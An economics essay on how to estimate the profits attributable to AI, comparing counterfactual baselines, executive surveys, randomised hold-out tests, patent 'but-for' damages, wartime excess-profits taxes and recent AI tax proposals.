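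### Comparing with the past or with rivals

Suppose every firm in an industry earned 100 before AI. Some firms adopt it and now earn 120, while the others earn 90. Adopters have gained 20 compared with their own past and 30 compared with their rivals.

Suppose every firm earned 100 before AI, and now adopters earn 120 and the others earn 90. If a recession cut every firm's profit by 10, adopters would have earned 90 without AI, so AI added 30 to their profit. But if the others lost 10 only because adopters took their customers, every firm would still earn 100 without AI, so AI added 20. In that case, comparing adopters with their rivals gives 30 because it adds the rivals' loss of 10 to the adopters' gain of 20.

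Now suppose every firm adopts AI. Before AI, each firm made 100 units for $9 each and sold them for $10 each, for a profit of $100. AI cuts the unit cost to $8.90, and competition cuts the price to $9.90, which saves each firm's customers $10 in total. Each firm's profit is still $100, so a comparison with the past shows no effect, and there are no rivals without AI to compare with. But if one firm alone gave up AI, its units would cost $9 again and still sell for $9.90, so it would earn only $90.

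| What happened | Profit with AI | If no firm had AI | If this firm alone gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some firms adopt; a recession costs every firm 10 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Some firms adopt and take customers from the rest | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| Every firm adopts and prices fall | 100 | 100 | 90 |

A manager deciding whether to keep paying for AI needs the last column, while a government asking how much AI has added to profits needs the second-to-last.

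Profit also comes from several inputs working together. Suppose a retailer buys an AI system that predicts demand and spends a year tidying its sales records. The AI alone would have added 2 to profit and the tidy records alone 4, but together they add 20. Removing the AI would now reduce profit by 16. Shapley's rule would credit AI with 9, which is no use for deciding whether to remove the AI or whether to buy it without tidying the records. The tidying also lowered profit in the year before the AI started working, which makes the later improvement look larger in the accounts than it was.

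### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. If the other 11% all work at firms that use AI, about 16% of those firms noticed an effect. The average reported gain was 0.29%, and executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

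These averages depend on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. Executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. About 12% of executives chose that band. If they meant 15%, the average expectation would be about 2.3%.

Productivity in the survey means sales per employee, which can rise while profit falls. Suppose a firm with ten employees and annual sales of $1 million replaces an employee who costs $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $70,000 a year. If sales stay the same, sales per employee rise by 11% and profit falls by $10,000.

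The executives forecast their own firms' sales and employment well, as Yotzov and colleagues confirmed by checking earlier forecasts a year later. This is good evidence that they know their businesses, but weaker evidence that their estimates of AI's effect are right, since nobody can check those against a version of the firm without AI. When every firm has adopted AI and prices have fallen, an executive whose profit is unchanged might sincerely report no effect. Still, the executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, so small effects are plausible.

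### Successful firms adopt first

Linking adoption to company accounts replaces executives' opinions with recorded figures, but it brings back the selection problem. Yotzov and colleagues matched British executives' answers to their firms' filed accounts. Firms that were larger, paid more or produced more per employee were more likely to use AI, and firms with older directors were less likely to. Anyone who compared the profits of users and non-users would therefore credit AI with advantages that many users probably already had.

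Difference-in-differences would remove any lead in profit that adopters had before AI, but it would still overstate AI's effect if they were already growing faster. In the British data, firms that used AI also had faster productivity growth in 2025. AI may have caused that growth, or improving firms may have had more money and attention to spare for AI. A single comparison can't separate these two explanations.

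The survey has its own selection problem because it leaves out firms that have closed. If AI helped some firms drive others out of business, the answers include the survivors' gains but not the closed firms' losses.

Studying share prices is one way to avoid the bias that arises because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt and others, which found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI gained 5% in value relative to other firms in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. These firms had hired their staff before ChatGPT existed, so the comparison doesn't depend on which firms chose to adopt it. But the 5% reflects investors' expectations rather than actual profits. It is also a relative figure, so it doesn't show whether the exposed firms gained value or the others lost it.

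### Keeping some customers on the old system

A company can get a proper control group by running a hold-out test, in which it gives most customers a new feature and keeps a random group on the old version. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven similar randomised tests, often with equal-sized groups, at a large cross-border shopping website in 2023 and 2024, and uses detailed sales data available for five of them.

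| Use of AI | What the control group got | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no customer service was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches | Basic translation of the search | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Descriptions written by people, or none | +2.1% |
| Personalised phone notifications | Mostly standard messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
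| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

Random assignment means keener customers can't explain these results. But managers chose the uses they thought most promising, so the average use of AI in retail may well achieve less.

The chatbot's 16.3% gain is measured against having nobody to ask. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers who had a chatbot that could pass them to a person spent 25% more than customers with no service, and 11.5% more than customers served only by people, though the evidence for the last figure is weak. If people alone add roughly as much as the chatbot alone, the two separate gains add up to more than 30%. The combined service gained only 25%, so each seems partly to replace the other, although Fang and colleagues see strong complementarity between AI and staff.

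Estimating the effect on profit also requires counting costs. The chatbot added about 27 cents of sales per customer. If the website keeps 10% of its sales as profit before paying for the chatbot, that is 2.7 cents, and a chatbot that costs 3 cents per customer loses money. If the baseline is human agents, a chatbot that sells no more than they do may still raise profit by saving their wages. In another of the seven tests, agents in the Philippines who normally answered in English got live AI translation, and the website reported a 5.2% rise in customer satisfaction. Native speakers would have cost about three times as much. If the website would otherwise have hired them, most of the AI's contribution to profit is a saving on wages, which the test did not measure.

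Both groups of customers see the same prices and can use the same rival websites, so a hold-out test estimates what the company would lose if it alone gave up AI. If the firms in the last row of the first table ran such tests, each would find that AI was worth $10, even though no firm's profit had changed. Fang and colleagues add up the four uses with positive estimates to get about $5 of extra sales per customer a year, but acknowledge that competition could cancel such gains once the whole industry adopts AI.

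### "But-for" profits in court

Courts already have to estimate counterfactual profits. When one company infringes another's patent in the United States, the patent owner can claim the profit it would have made "but for" the infringement. The two sides usually argue about what the infringer would have done instead of infringing.

*Grain Processing Corp. v. American Maize-Products Co* (Federal Circuit, 1999) was a patent dispute over a starch-based food additive. Grain Processing argued that without the infringing product, customers would have bought its product instead. But when American Maize had to change its recipe, it switched to a non-infringing process in two weeks. The new process cost 2.3% more, and customers noticed no difference. The court concluded that without infringing, American Maize would have used this process all along and kept its customers, so Grain Processing had lost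 no sales. Grain Processing had also asked for a 28% royalty on any infringing sales that lost profits did not cover. It received 3%, which roughly matched the extra cost of the alternative process.

The same reasoning would lower many estimates of the profit from a particular AI model. Suppose a company earns $10 million from a service built on one model, and a rival's model would have done the job for $300,000 more. The first model is responsible for $300,000 of profit, even if generative AI as a whole is responsible for all $10 million. Hausman, Leonard and Sidak (2007) observe that in patent cases, the number of lost sales usually depends on which non-infringing alternatives existed.

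The Federal Circuit also set a standard of proof that would suit AI. If the alternative was not on sale at the time, the infringer must show that it was available, and "substitutes only theoretically possible" don't count. American Maize met this standard because it had the ingredients, equipment and knowledge throughout. Similarly, a company that says it could have used another model in 2024 would need to show that a good enough one existed then, and a model released in 2026 would not prove that. The rule would be hard to apply to a company that says it would have hired people instead, because the company would have to show that it could have found them and still made money.

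Apportionment deals with profits that have several sources. According to the law firm Klarquist's *Lost Profits*, the Federal Circuit ruled in March 2025 that a patent owner could not recover profits on unpatented parts merely because they were usually sold with patented ones. The patented and unpatented parts had to form a "functional unit". In an earlier case, the owner of a patent on wheelchair restraints for buses could not claim the profits on ordinary passenger seats. By analogy, the profit on an office software package would not count as profit from its AI assistant just because customers buy the two together. It might count if the package hardly worked without the assistant.

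Copyright law divides profits more roughly. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), the US Supreme Court approved an award of only 20% of a film's profits to the playwrights whose work the studio had copied, because much of the film's success was due to the stars, the director and others. The 20% did not come from an experiment. Under current US law, the copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's revenue, and the infringer has to prove its costs and the share of profit that came from other sources. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is poor, so a similar rule for AI could matter more than the method of calculation.

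### Taxing profits made in wartime

Governments faced the problem on a larger scale when they tried to tax profits due to war. Twenty-two countries adopted an excess-profits tax early in the First World War, according to *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022). Their two main baselines for normal profit were a firm's average profit before the war and a fixed percentage of its capital. Denmark's 1915 tax, for example, used the firm's average profit over three pre-war years or 5% of its assets.

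The first baseline, past earnings, is meant to isolate gains from the war. The second, based on capital, captures any unusually high return, whatever its cause. Under the American law of 1918, firms paid whichever tax was larger, but from 1940 they could choose the method with the smaller tax. Shoup's *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42* gives early figures for 1941 that show the firms that paid split almost evenly, with 18,760 choosing past earnings and 18,337 choosing capital.

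Past earnings are a poor guide for a firm that was growing, so Congress allowed a form of trend extrapolation. A firm that had earned 60, 80, 100 and 120 in the four years before the war could use 120 as its baseline instead of the average, 90. Firms could also ask for a hypothetical baseline, based on what they would have earned without a flood, a price war or bad management. Shoup wondered whether officials who imagined a firm with better products before the war would also have to imagine how its competitors would have responded. The example of adopters and rivals raises the same difficulty.

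The choice of baseline could determine almost all of a company's tax bill. In *Ray Campbell, Wise & Wright, Inc. v. Commissioner*, a firm with $3,000 of capital had a tax-free allowance for 1943 of $0 if based on its past income, or $240 if based on its capital. It claimed $35,900, based on what it said its normal earnings would have been.

When the Korean War began, Congress wanted to tax the extra profits that firms made because of the war, but it no longer trusted estimates of what they would have earned without it. The Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1950) describes earlier claims based on such estimates as slow, expensive and "largely a matter of subjective judgment", which favoured firms that could afford to argue. The committee replaced them with formulas that let firms work out what they owed. For example, a firm whose earlier profits had suffered from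 a strike or fire could calculate its baseline by multiplying its assets by the average return in its industry. The committee also cut every firm's past earnings by 15% because it considered 1946 to 1949 unusually prosperous, though nobody could show that 15% was the right figure.

### Would the wartime baselines work for AI?

The examples below apply the two wartime baselines to invented present-day firms, with 8% as the normal return. All figures are in millions of dollars.

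| Firm | Average profit before AI | Capital | Profit now | Excess over the past | Excess over 8% of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Retailer that adopts AI | 100 | 1,000 | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| New consultancy that relies on AI | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

Using past profit as the baseline counts all of the developer's current profit as due to AI, because the company used to earn nothing, while the other method gives it a large allowance for its data centres. The retailer's excess over 8% includes 20 that it was already making before AI. Neither method establishes whether AI caused the profit, so both would also count gains from a popular product or a rival's bankruptcy.

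The start of a war is easier to date than the start of AI's effect on profits. The 1950 excess profits tax applied from 1 July, days after the fighting in Korea began. Firms were using machine learning long before ChatGPT, so any starting year for AI would be partly arbitrary, and a late one would include some of AI's gains in the baseline. A baseline that rises with capital can also encourage firms to add capital they don't need. In the 1940s, Congress counted only half of borrowed money as capital because, Shoup explains, it feared strong firms would borrow money they had no use for. An AI company might similarly build data centres it barely needed in order to raise its baseline.

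*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) instead identifies AI profits by their cause. It describes a promise that AI companies would make in advance to give away a large part of any enormous future profits, defined as profits a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. Taken literally, this definition has the same ambiguity as the first example. Once every firm has transformative AI, a firm that gave it up might earn nothing. All of its profit would then depend on AI, even if AI had not raised profits at all.

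The full proposal makes this workable by using the size of a firm's profits as a stand-in for their cause. A firm gives away a larger share as its profits grow relative to the world economy. One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, and no company has ever earned that much, so profits on that scale would probably come from something extraordinary. The drawback is that ten AI companies earning $200 billion each could all stay below a 1% threshold, although their combined profits would be $2 trillion.

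Several American proposals of 2026 avoid measuring AI's profits. One reason is that there may be little profit to tax yet. CQ Roll Call's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (2026) points out that many AI companies are not profitable. Leddy's *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that certain AI companies hand over half of their shares in a one-time tax. The public would then receive half of any later dividends, and no one would need to estimate how much AI had earned. Someone would still have to decide which companies the tax covers. The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* reports a threshold of $200 million in AI-related gross receipts, so a company that sells AI as part of a larger package would have to work out how much of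 its revenue came from AI. If the tax covered all of a diversified company, it would also take half of the profits unrelated to AI.

Senator Ron Wyden has suggested taxing the revenue of data centres at a low single-digit rate. Revenue is easier to measure than profit, but Michel (2026) objects that the tax could take more than 100% of a company's profit. A 3% tax would do so for any data centre whose pre-tax profit is less than 3% of its revenue, unless it could pass the tax on to customers.

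A House bill described by Fortune (2026) would tax major AI companies at a rate that rises automatically with unemployment, and spend the money on creating jobs. The rate would rise in a recession that AI had not caused and stay low if AI greatly increased profits without raising unemployment. That may be acceptable if the aim is to insure workers against unemployment, but it would be a poor way to recover AI's profits because companies could owe more tax in years when they earned less from AI.
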